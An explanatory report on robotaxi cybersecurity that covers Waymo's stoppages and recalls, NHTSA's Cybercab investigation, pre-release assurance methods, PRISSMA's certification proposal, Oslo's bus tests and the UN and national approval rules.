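Waymo said the cause was a shortage of remote assistance, not a lost connection or a software crash. It was also a design gap, because the cars depended on a service that a single event could overload. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

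During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then promised a fleet-wide update that would let cars cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively", according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Cars that ask human assistants for help less often will cause fewer delays, but people will also check fewer of their decisions. The effect on safety depends on how often the assistants were catching mistakes.

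Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco traffic again on 4 July 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars caught in holiday gridlock drained their batteries while idling and obstructed the streets for hours. The cause looks like poor planning for the event rather than a fault in the driving software. An update could make cars leave earlier to recharge, but it cannot move a car with an empty battery. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for tougher standards during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

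Both stoppages began by accident, but they are the closest thing to a real test of the models in which hacked cars block a city. Someone who deliberately overloaded the remote assistance service might cause a similar jam without taking control of any car.

### Closed lanes on freeways

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and entered freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how it handled closures. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

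Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. It began sending out new software on 16 June, resumed some freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The update also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which limits the harm if the detection is uncertain.

KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving, after multiple incidents in the Bay Area, until the company corrects the problems. Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). It had allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas.

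A fleet's good record on one kind of road is weak evidence about its safety on another. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) makes a similar point about new cities, where the cars keep encountering situations nobody prepared them for. However, the authorities could restrict freeway trips and still keep the safety benefit on city streets.

### Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox

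Tesla put its Cybercab into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and Tesla itself certified that the car met all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day.

NHTSA has opened an investigation into Tesla's certification of the Cybercab under the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). It will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that some of the standards do not apply to a car without manual controls. NHTSA had not found the Cybercab unsafe or non-compliant when it opened the investigation, and its summary does not mention cybersecurity.

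Unlike Tesla, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox asked NHTSA for permission, which it received in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). The regulator therefore decided on Zoox's request in advance, but began examining Tesla's reasoning only once passengers could ride in the car. Neither self-certification nor permission shows how well the cars drive or resist an intruder.

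Tesla's Cybercab deployment began on a smaller scale than some reports implied. Texas had registered only 45 Cybercabs by early September, according to 林 (2026), in *無人計程車最大風險是駭客 專家：仍比人類開車安全*, so NHTSA still had time to find a problem before it could affect many people. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) refers to about 1,000 cars in Austin, but that is NHTSA's estimate of how many the investigation covers.

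### Attacks on cars in public use

The official documents on Cruise, Waymo and the Cybercab attribute the problems to mistakes in software, design and remote assistance, and none of them blames an attacker.

People have deliberately interfered with other cars in everyday use. In 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin found that their cars would not start or their horns would not stop honking. Wired reported that police had arrested a former dealership employee, who allegedly misused a system for immobilising the cars of customers who missed payments. Thieves have exploited weak contactless keys for years. The South Korean Tesla owners who unlocked a driving feature had tampered with their own cars.

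None of these cases involved a stranger maliciously taking over the steering or brakes of a moving car. The Jeep demonstration showed remote interference with a car at motorway speed, but the driver had agreed to it. These cases do not prove that a malicious takeover has never happened. The federal robotaxi reports cover crashes, so they can omit an intrusion that failed, went unnoticed or only exposed data.

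This thin record could mean that the threat is overstated. Robotaxis are famous, some people dislike them, and they drive the same streets every day. If a remote takeover were easy, someone might well have done it by now. Criminals who want money also have simpler options, such as stealing an ordinary car or attacking a company's office computers.

The lack of known attacks may instead mean that serious attackers have not yet tried, perhaps because the fleets are still small. Waymo's recall covered fewer than 4,000 cars, while some carmakers' back-end systems serve millions. Researchers have also repeatedly found serious flaws in carmakers' systems without any sign that criminals had found them first, so robotaxi fleets could have exploitable flaws even if no attacks are known.

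A few years without a major attack on a robotaxi fleet cannot establish how likely one is. Suppose an observer considers it equally likely that the annual chance of such an attack is 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. After five years without one, the probability that the higher figure is right falls only from 50 to 37 per cent. If attackers are waiting for larger fleets, it should fall even less. Records of attempted intrusions would be more informative, because they would show whether defences had stopped attackers or nobody had tried.

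The record so far supports the first reading for crude, frequent attacks, which would probably have left traces by now. It offers little reassurance about a rare, well-prepared attack on a whole fleet.

In the September interview that 林 reports, Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, called cybersecurity and hacking the biggest risk of robotaxis but still considered the cars generally safer than human drivers. With enough support, she said, they might be five or even ten times as safe, because people get tired and distracted. Her lower figure is consistent with Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes, which is a factor of about 5.6. No comparable data exist for hacking, so her view of that risk is an expert judgement.

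Kockelman's two claims are compatible, because safer driving prevents crashes a few at a time, while an attack could cause many at once. Waymo's cars have had about 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In a fleet of 3,871 cars, an attack that made one car in 70 cause such a crash would cancel that gain. The attacker would need to control how the cars move, which goes far beyond the attack she described, in which malicious software forces cars to stop until engineers remove it.

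## Assurance evidence that developers can produce before release

The record of robotaxi fleets provides little evidence about rare attacks, so most security evidence has to come from examining the system before release. No single method is enough, so a "robustly validated" car would need results from several methods that cover each other's gaps, and an argument that connects those results to the claim that the car is secure.

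The updater can illustrate most of the methods. It is the program in the car that receives, checks and installs over-the-air updates, so anyone who controls it can replace much of the car's other software.

### What each method finds and misses

Threat analysis comes first because it determines what the other methods should examine. Besides rating threats under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts can use a checklist called STRIDE, which covers six kinds of threat: posing as someone else, tampering, denying an action afterwards, leaking information, blocking a service, and gaining extra privileges. For the updater, analysts using STRIDE would ask whether someone could pose as the manufacturer's server or block a repair from reaching the car. Threat analysis can reveal a missing protection before anyone has written any code, but it can't find programming mistakes or threats from attackers the analysts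 leave out.

Code analysis tools search a program's source code for dangerous patterns without running the program. In the updater, they might find code that copies data without checking its length. Haque and colleagues used three such tools on open-source driving software: Apollo and Autoware Core, which are meant for Levels 3 and 4, and openpilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system. One of the tools, Semgrep, also checked each project's third-party components.

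| Project | Code warnings, Flawfinder and Bandit | Code warnings, Semgrep | Components scanned, Semgrep | Component warnings, Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 725 | 71 | 1,515 | 91 |
| openpilot | 1,489 | 57 | 314 | 1 |
| Autoware Core | 35 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Flawfinder and Bandit together produced between five and 26 times as many code warnings as Semgrep, so the totals depend heavily on the tool. Some warnings are false alarms, and the researchers did not run the software to see which flaws an attacker could use. They also list 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot after analysing only 481, so that figure must count warnings rather than files. Code analysis can miss mistakes that follow no known pattern, such as an updater that checks signatures correctly but trusts the wrong key.

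Developers can check third-party components by comparing a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product, with public records of known flaws. Using a second set of tools, Haque and colleagues found known flaws in 84 of Apollo's 1,532 components, including ten critical ones. The critical flaws they single out are in JavaScript packages normally used for web pages, so these flaws may have no connection with the brakes. Apollo contained but did not use some of the flawed components that Semgrep found.

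Semgrep scanned no components of Autoware Core, so its result of zero is not reassuring. Even a complete component list can't reveal unreported flaws or recently planted malicious code. Haque and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 4,669 malicious files in the main public collection of Python packages.

Fuzz testing runs a program on many malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash or misuse memory. Suppose the updater crashes only when four bytes in a file have one exact value. Trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values at 1,000 a second would take about 50 days. If the program compares the bytes one at a time, a fuzzer that can detect each correct byte needs at most 256 tries per byte, or about a second in total.

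Fuzzing will not produce a valid digital signature by chance, so the code that runs after the signature check goes untested unless engineers build a test version without the check. Fuzzing can also miss errors that don't cause a crash, such as installing an update meant for a different model.

In penetration testing, skilled people try to break into the finished system. They can combine weaknesses that look minor separately, and may find that the updater rejects a forged file from the internet but accepts it from a workshop tool. If they fail, the strength of that evidence depends on their time, skill and equipment. Bannour, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues point out in *Cybersecurity Objectives for Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a report from the French research project PRISSMA, that 10 days of testing give less confidence than 40. They add that a junior tester from the developer's own company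 may get different results from a senior outsider. A certificate that mentions a penetration test should therefore state who did the test and how long it took.

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written requirement for every possible input. Engineers could prove, for example, that the updater never installs a file that has failed its signature check. Proof is easiest for small components. A component with 20 on-off settings has about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Checking every combination of 60 settings would take more than 36,000 years at a million per second. Proof tools can avoid checking every combination, but the work still tends to grow quickly with the size of the program.

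Better tools can let engineers prove more, but a proof can't show that they chose the right requirement. A proof also depends on the chip carrying out every instruction correctly, which fault injection can prevent.

Hardware measures limit what an intruder can do even if other methods miss a flaw. With secure boot, a chip starts from permanent code that checks the signature of the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it. Protected storage keeps secret keys in a separate part of the hardware that can use them without revealing them. Neither measure helps if the manufacturer signs software that contains a flaw, and fault injection can defeat a weak design. PRISSMA would have developers justify the security of the start-up sequence and document how they create, store and distribute keys. An evaluator would then compare the product's encryption results with those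 of a trusted implementation.

### Why learned driving software is harder to check

A neural network's behaviour comes mainly from numbers learned in training rather than rules that a programmer wrote. Developers can analyse the code that runs the network, but that code could be identical whether the network had learned to recognise pedestrians well or badly. A component list can name a network that the developer obtained elsewhere, but it won't normally show that the training data included too few people in wheelchairs.

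A neural network that mistakes a child for a shadow does not crash, so fuzz testers need another way to identify wrong answers. There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. The number of possible 100-by-100-pixel images in 256 shades of grey is about 24,000 digits long, and nearly all of these images look like noise. Testers therefore have to concentrate on realistic scenes, and they need some measure of how well they have covered them. In the European Commission research report *Testing and certification of automated vehicles*, Baldini (2020) recommended agreeing on common measures of this kind.

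Formal proof needs an exact requirement, and nobody can mathematically define every pattern of pixels that represents a pedestrian. Engineers can prove narrower properties, for example that slight changes in brightness won't alter a neural network's output for one particular image. Such a proof doesn't cover a different image or a sticker on a sign.

Penetration testers can still try to deceive the finished car, as researchers have done with signs and lasers. Such testing can be very costly, so PRISSMA's proposal limits it. The evaluator surveys known attacks on comparable networks and does a basic assessment of whether they would work. The developer provides arguments about which attacks apply, which makes the test affordable but less independent.

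Secure boot works as well for learned software as for any other, because a manufacturer can sign the file containing the neural network's weights. This ensures that the car runs the network the manufacturer tested, but not that the network is good. Developers can also surround a network with simpler software they can analyse. For example, a separate program could brake whenever the car is going too fast to stop within the clear distance ahead. Engineers could prove that the program applies this rule correctly, but it would still depend on sensors and perception software to measure the distance.

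### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case connects test results and other evidence to the claim that they are meant to support. Without one, a regulator might receive thousands of pages of results and still not know whether they cover the main risks. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, use a method called Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed. It allows five kinds of step in an argument:

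- making an abstract claim more specific
- replacing a claim with one that is equivalent or more useful
- splitting a claim into smaller ones
- supporting a claim with a calculation
- supporting a claim with evidence.

Side claims explain why a step is justified. The method also requires developers to look for defeaters, which are objections that would undermine the argument if they were true. Developers have to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Here is a simplified case for the updater:

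| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car installs only updates that the manufacturer currently authorises. |
| Argument | The updater rejects files without a valid signature, outsiders cannot obtain the signing key, and software cannot enter the car in any other way. |
| Side claim | These three conditions are enough to establish the claim. |
| Evidence | A formal proof of the signature check, an audit of key storage, and a penetration test of the finished car. |
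| Defeater | An old update with a known flaw still has a valid signature. |

The defeater shows that the side claim is false, because all three conditions can hold while the car installs software that the manufacturer has withdrawn. Engineers could make the updater refuse any version older than the installed one, and add a test of this to the evidence. If a new update then turned out to be faulty, the manufacturer would have to reissue the previous software under a higher version number instead of simply restoring it, and the engineers should test that too.

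Chen and colleagues apply the method to a whole vehicle. Their top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe, which they replace with the more testable claim that it meets all its requirements. They add a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. Much of the difficulty is in supporting this side claim, since verification alone cannot do so.

The researchers then divide the case into 15 stages across three phases, which are requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. At each stage, the developer must show that the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment are suitable, and provide a separate check of the evidence for each of the five. This gives ten parts per stage and at least 150 in total, so they propose using spreadsheets and automation to manage them.

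An assurance case can have all its parts and still leave considerable doubt. If all 150 parts had to be right, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 22 per cent. In practice, a case can withstand some weak parts, since a tester with weak qualifications may still find a fault. But a regulator should not assume that the whole case is as strong as its typical part.

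The framework's case study is about AV2.0, a driving system from the British company Wayve that uses a single neural network for all driving tasks. One researcher works at Wayve and the others at the University of Warwick. The case they describe includes the documents used to set requirements, the people who carry out tests, and the methods for monitoring the system after deployment.

For the test team, the evidence consists of CVs, which are checked in a report on whether each person is suitably qualified. For requirements, the evidence includes a report that scores the quality of the data for training and testing the network. The case study lists the types of evidence a developer should collect but does not give Wayve's results, so it can't show whether AV2.0 is safe.

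The framework is also mainly about safety. Its case study schedules threat analysis, attack monitoring and security patches for after deployment. A case for approving a car would need the threat analysis much earlier, along with security test results.

Chen and colleagues mention the criticism that developers sometimes use an older notation for safety cases to document decisions they have already made. Assurance 2.0 carries the same risk if the developer writes both the case and the defeaters. Letting an outside reviewer add defeaters would make the case more convincing.

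### A French proposal for independent evaluation

PRISSMA ran from April 2021 to April 2024 and aimed mainly at Level 4 road transport. Its proposed cybersecurity scheme would add to type approval, not replace it. The scheme separates five roles:

- A sponsor requests the evaluation.
- The developer provides the product and the technical documents.
- Accredited, independent auditors examine sites and the whole transport system.
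- Qualified evaluators test individual products and have to renew their qualification every two years.
- A scheme owner supervises the process and keeps the requirements up to date.

Bannour and colleagues wanted outsiders to do the evaluations because developers may overlook their own mistakes or be tempted to make the results look better. They suggested several possible scheme owners, including ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, and UTAC, a vehicle-testing organisation.

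PRISSMA's proposed product evaluation is a compromise between two existing schemes. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, can give very high confidence but takes months or even years. CSPN, a French alternative, is faster and cheaper but may be too limited for products whose failure could kill passengers. PRISSMA keeps much of CSPN and adds reviews of the product's design, functional tests and instructions. Reviewing the instructions matters because, as Bannour and colleagues note, many security products arrive with protections switched off or not configured.

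The scheme produces three kinds of certificate:

| Certificate | What it covers | Validity | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A critical component, such as a communication unit | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | Monthly report on newly discovered vulnerabilities |
| Site | A developer's premises or a control centre | 3 years | Annual audit |
| Whole system | Vehicles, infrastructure and sites together | 3 years | Annual audit and valid certificates for all critical components |

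Site certificates cover the remote-control centres and developers' computers that a test of the vehicle alone would miss.

A product certificate covers only the exact version that the evaluator examined, so changing even one byte of code creates a version it does not cover. To avoid repeating the whole evaluation after every update, the developer, the evaluator and the scheme owner would assess what had changed and repeat only the affected tests. For frequently updated software, the speed of this process matters more than the five-year limit. Bannour and colleagues had not yet worked out the details of this process.

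The penalties could also delay security repairs. A developer whose site loses its certificate is not allowed to supply updates until the site is recertified. This keeps a compromised site from sending harmful software to vehicles, but it also blocks repairs for flaws that attackers are already using. The scheme would need an emergency procedure, perhaps with an outside evaluator checking the repair.

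Bannour and colleagues expected the first evaluations to fail, so they proposed starting with experimental evaluations, followed by a trial phase in which vehicles could operate under limits such as low speed, and only then full certification. The scheme describes in detail what an authority could demand, but it was a proposal, with no results to show how many flaws it would catch or what it would cost.

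### Motional's public process

Motional, an American robotaxi developer, has published its Autonomous Vehicle Cybersecurity Development Lifecycle (AVCDL), which sets out how to build security into a vehicle from design to disposal. The public repository, nutonomy's *AVCDL*, describes the required processes, the documents each should produce, and how those documents correspond to ISO/SAE 21434 and other rules. Its GitHub description lists threat modelling, fuzz testing and penetration testing among its topics.

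The lifecycle also covers suppliers. According to GitHub's *Supply Chain Material*, the customer asks potential suppliers about their cybersecurity processes before requesting a price. Motional's *Yours Mine and Ours AVCDL and Cybersecurity Interface Agreements* explains that a written agreement then states who is responsible for each security task, what documents each side will produce and how they will share information. Without such an agreement, a carmaker might assume that its chip supplier had fuzz-tested the Wi-Fi software while the supplier expected the carmaker to do it.

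Motional asked the German testing company TÜV SÜD to assess the lifecycle against ISO/SAE 21434 and the UN cybersecurity regulation. Maass (2022) reports in *Winning Together* that TÜV SÜD began with a general review in 2021, followed by a detailed one. It then brought in another reviewer, partly because assessments of this kind were new. Motional added to the documents in response to each round, and TÜV SÜD eventually confirmed that the lifecycle met the relevant requirements. Maass was Motional's cybersecurity lead, so his praise for the result is not independent, but Motional also published the assessment letters.

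TÜV SÜD assessed a process rather than a car, so its confirmation is evidence that a team following the lifecycle will do the required work and record it. It does not show that Motional's engineers followed every step or that their penetration testers failed to break in. PRISSMA's product evaluation would come closer to establishing both points.

Because the lifecycle is published, other companies can adopt it for free, and outsiders can check it for gaps. The consultancy Exponent (2025) was still presenting it as a comprehensive framework in December 2025, which suggests continuing interest but doesn't show how many developers use it.

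### A buyer tests its own buses

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding Akershus region, tested two electric buses in 2025 rather than relying on manufacturers' evidence alone. It tested them inside a mountain, where they were cut off from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Both had human drivers.

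Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes tests of a Dutch bus and a Chinese bus made by Yutong. Only the Chinese bus could receive over-the-air updates, and Yutong could reach the control system for its battery and power supply over the mobile network. The report concludes that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send images out. Experts also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong used, and the platform's provider corrected them.

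Ruter did not report stopping a bus remotely, although the title of Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) suggests that it did. The Danish operator Movia, which heard the findings at a conference, said they showed that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. The two accounts are compatible if "control" means driving the bus, since switching off its power requires much less access. Yutong told The Guardian that it followed local laws and used the buses' data only for maintenance and improvement.

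The test shows why it matters who does the threat analysis. A maker will usually treat its own access as legitimate and ask how to keep others from using it. A public buyer also has to ask what would happen if the maker, or a government with power over it, misused that access. According to Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) in *ITS Norway mener*, the buses had met all official requirements. Those requirements were based on the assumption that the supply chain could be trusted. Tjomsland works on Lion Cage, the project behind the bus tests.

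Ruter decided to set stricter purchasing requirements, develop firewalls that keep control local, and delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached a bus. It considered the Yutong bus easy to isolate because its critical systems had only one connection to the outside. Inspecting the updates may be harder. Breivik and Tjomsland report that the maker encrypts them and does not open the process to outsiders. Delaying updates would also delay urgent repairs.

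Some people in the Norwegian debate suggested removing the SIM card. Breivik and Tjomsland reply that the 2025 tests had not shown that this works, and that further tests in autumn 2026 would examine it. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, satellite signals or a hidden electronic SIM might provide other ways to access the vehicle.

The example has already influenced other buyers. *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reported in September that Movia planned to tighten its security. Norway's government has proposed security guidance for public bus buyers, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). But a test of one bus from each maker applies only to the models and software examined. Ruter, which has more than 100 Yutong buses, can afford such a test, whereas someone buying a single car has to rely on the manufacturer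 or an approval authority.

### How many developers tested for security

Surveys can give some idea of how often developers use these methods. For *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues surveyed people who had worked on autonomous systems or used a related method of software design. They collected the answers between April and June 2019, about six years before publication.

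About ten of the 41 people who answered the question about certification (24 per cent) said their system had gone through a certification process. They named NASA standards, a security configuration guide and internal standards, so the certification did not necessarily come from an outside authority.

Thirty-six people answered the question about what their projects had verified and validated:

| Property | Share of respondents |
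|---|---|
| Performance | 83% |
| Correctness | 78% |
| Robustness | 61% |
| Safety | 56% |
| Security | 11% |

The 11 per cent is four of the 36 people, and those four had also checked the other four properties. In this small group, only the most thorough projects tested security. Even if the 36 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 per cent.

Few projects checked the software they had taken from elsewhere. Of 30 respondents, 63 per cent said that at least 30 per cent of the code in their autonomous components was reused. But only 19 per cent of the 33 who answered a later question had specifically verified and validated what they reused. Of 32 respondents, a quarter reported bugs caused by reuse. These answers are consistent with the pattern in Apollo, where third-party components had brought in known flaws.

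The survey is weak evidence about robotaxis today. About 40 per cent of respondents worked in the space industry and only 9 per cent in the car industry. The researchers found participants through contacts, mailing lists and conferences, and many skipped questions. Only 12 per cent of the autonomous components used machine learning, so most projects did not face the particular problems of driving software that learns from data. The answers also predate ISO/SAE 21434, which was published in 2021, and carmakers may test security much more often now.

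Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey. The new version will need responses from many more car developers to show whether they have improved, and it should ask what their security tests found as well as whether they ran any.

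## What approval rules require and what effect they have had

When developers answered the survey in 2019, no UN vehicle regulation required security testing. UN Regulation No. 155, which *Cyber Security Approval Criteria* (2024) describes as the first regulation on automotive cybersecurity, makes security a condition for approving new models. By June 2023, 58 parties to the underlying UN agreement were applying it, according to the vehicle regulation database GlobalAutoRegs (2023). The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* states that in the EU it has covered newly approved models since July 2022 and existing models since July 2024.

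### Auditing the manufacturer

Under Regulation 155, an authority first examines how the manufacturer manages cybersecurity across the company, and then examines each model.

The manufacturer must show that it has processes for identifying and treating risks, testing vehicles, keeping its risk assessments current, and detecting and responding to attacks. The processes must cover development, production and the period after production ends, until the last car of the model is off the road. UNECE also requires manufacturers to deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe", but does not define the term.

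When auditing a manufacturer, the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, conducts interviews as well as reading documents, and the guidelines of the Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport (2022) provide for an on-site audit. A manufacturer that passes receives the three-year certificate it needs before any model can be approved. The approval authority can recheck the manufacturer at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. The manufacturer could then lose the approval of every model that depends on the certificate.

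One country's authority can issue a carmaker's certificate and another's can approve the model. According to GlobalAutoRegs, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed in May 2026 that a single authority judge the company and the car together. A British paper from April 2026 had warned of major consequences for carmakers that use several authorities.

### Approving the model

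For each model, the manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test whether the protections work. An annex to the regulation lists 30 kinds of threat in seven groups, and the manufacturer must consider all of them, along with any other relevant risk. One is bypassing the separation between a car's networks, which is how the researchers reached the brakes of the 2014 Jeep. The list also includes false satellite signals and tampering with sensors, but not altered road signs. A manufacturer might still have to consider altered signs as another relevant risk, but nothing on the list would remind an authority to ask about them.

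The authority checks the documents and then, alone or with the manufacturer, tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the protections the manufacturer described. The authority tests only a sample of those protections, concentrating on the highest risks.

It must refuse approval if the manufacturer:

- did not consider a listed threat
- left a risk it had identified without adequate protection
- did too little testing of its own
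- gave the authority too little information.

Under Regulation 155, inadequate cybersecurity can therefore block approval, which is the most workable meaning of "equal weight". But the regulation does not set a clear pass mark. Protections must be "proportionate" and testing "appropriate and sufficient", and each authority decides what those terms mean. To limit differences between countries, UNECE requires authorities to share their methods and minimum performance levels in a secure database at least 14 days before they first use them. Other authorities can then object.

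After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. The authority must verify this information and can order the manufacturer to fix what doesn't work. The rules are less clear for old cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked in May 2026 for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, and on what happens if the manufacturer has closed.

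### Servers, fleet operators and personal data

The annex begins with nine examples of threats to back-end servers, including employees who abuse their access, unauthorised access over the internet, and administrators who share data by mistake. The default password on two carmakers' login servers and Volkswagen's misconfigured applications would both fall under these examples.

The regulation is weaker on testing. The manufacturer must include external systems in its risk assessment, and the authority can ask about them when it checks the documents. But the authority has to test only "a vehicle of the vehicle type". It does not have to try to log in to the dealer portal or the employee panel, so it can approve a car whose back end no outsider has tested. For servers, the annex requires only "security controls" and refers to general web security guidance for examples.

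In April 2026 the UK pointed out a further gap in the regulation, which covers risks from a manufacturer's suppliers but not from customers such as companies that buy self-driving cars to run as taxis. If an intruder took over such a company's computers, the cars might obey commands that appeared to come from their legitimate operator. The UK proposed that manufacturers identify these risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

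The annex also covers theft of the owner's identity, address book and location data, and personal data left in a car when it changes hands. Poor protection against these threats can block approval. The regulation leaves the manufacturer's own use of the data to privacy law, so General Motors could have met every requirement while selling its customers' driving records.

### Software updates

Regulation 156 takes a similar approach to software updates. The manufacturer needs a certificate for the way it manages updates, and each model needs approval. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, give owners information about them, and keep a record of which software each car has. If an update fails partway through, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

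Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must determine whether it changes anything that an authority approved. If it does, the authority must agree to the change. Otherwise the manufacturer can release the update without waiting for its agreement. This reduces the conflict between testing an update thoroughly and fixing a known security flaw quickly, but it relies on the manufacturer to classify the update correctly.

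The Waymo update that made cars pass stopped school buses shows how hard it can be to tell whether an update is minor. A manufacturer that did not foresee this side effect might have described the update as minor. An authority would have caught the problem only if it had asked for regression tests that included school buses.

### The new rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Their technical requirements are largely the same, but their legal effects differ. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. Its members do not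 recognise one another's approvals, and each has to start its own process for adopting the rules, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains.

Under the official notice from the United Nations (2026), Regulation 185 will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object. The notice is dated 30 July 2026 and gives them six months to do so. Of the 62 parties, 13 would have to object, which seems unlikely because those who voted in June were unanimous. News reports disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News expected it to take about a month, while CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected January 2027, which matches the notice for Regulation 185.

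The rules have five main parts:

- The manufacturer must have a safety management system, which covers the automated driving system from development to the end of its use and is subject to audits.
- It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible.
- It must present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- It must monitor the cars in service and report safety problems.
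- The cars must record safety-relevant data.

The general standard requires the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The draft that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) commented on in February also required a car to stay still after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it otherwise. A Cruise car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath would have broken that requirement.

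A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The February draft let countries choose whether to run their own tests. In September, the UK reported that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no instructions for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If nobody corrects this, two authorities could apply the same requirement very differently.

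The UK has also suggested considering new requirements for how a car behaves when expected remote support does not arrive. That would address the problem that stranded Waymo cars during the San Francisco power cut. Japan wants to consider specific requirements for systems in which a single neural network does all the driving, because it is hard to see how such a system reached a decision or to reproduce its mistakes.

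The automated-driving rules leave most cybersecurity detail to other regulations. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security testing, says the rules treat cybersecurity as a responsibility throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with Regulations 155 and 156. The rules' reporting duties also cover security problems. Proposed guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would require manufacturers to report any identified threat to a safety-relevant ECU.

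This division of labour works in Europe, where a self-driving car also needs approval under Regulation 155. A country that adopts only the global rules would need its own law to set out the threat list, require an audit of the manufacturer and allow regulators to refuse approval on security grounds.

### How the EU, the UK, China and the United States compare

Approval under Regulation 155 is compulsory in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also sets the EU's own rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The EU can make UN vehicle regulations part of its own law by publishing them in the Official Journal (European Commission, 2025), and it can do this with Regulation 185 once that regulation enters into force.

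The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a government authorisation for self-driving vehicles, separate from type approval. The Act requires safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also lets the government license companies that operate vehicles with nobody responsible on board. Those licences could include security conditions for operators, which Regulation 155 lacks, but the Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations. The government has planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

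China has its own compulsory standards for vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496), which have applied to new models since January 2026. The cybersecurity standard combines an assessment of the manufacturer's cybersecurity management with technical requirements and test methods. A third standard, covering automated driving at Levels 3 and 4, will apply to new models from July 2027 and all models from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A Chinese official told the UN working group that the national rules were based on the draft global regulation but were more detailed.

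Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars against federal safety standards, but none of those standards covers cybersecurity. NHTSA offers voluntary cybersecurity guidance and can seek a recall if a flaw makes a car unsafe. In October 2026 it outlined an update of its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters for the update, including ones on safety cases, remote assistance and data governance, but none on cybersecurity. NHTSA is accepting comments until July 2027 and could still add a chapter on cybersecurity or cover it in another chapter.

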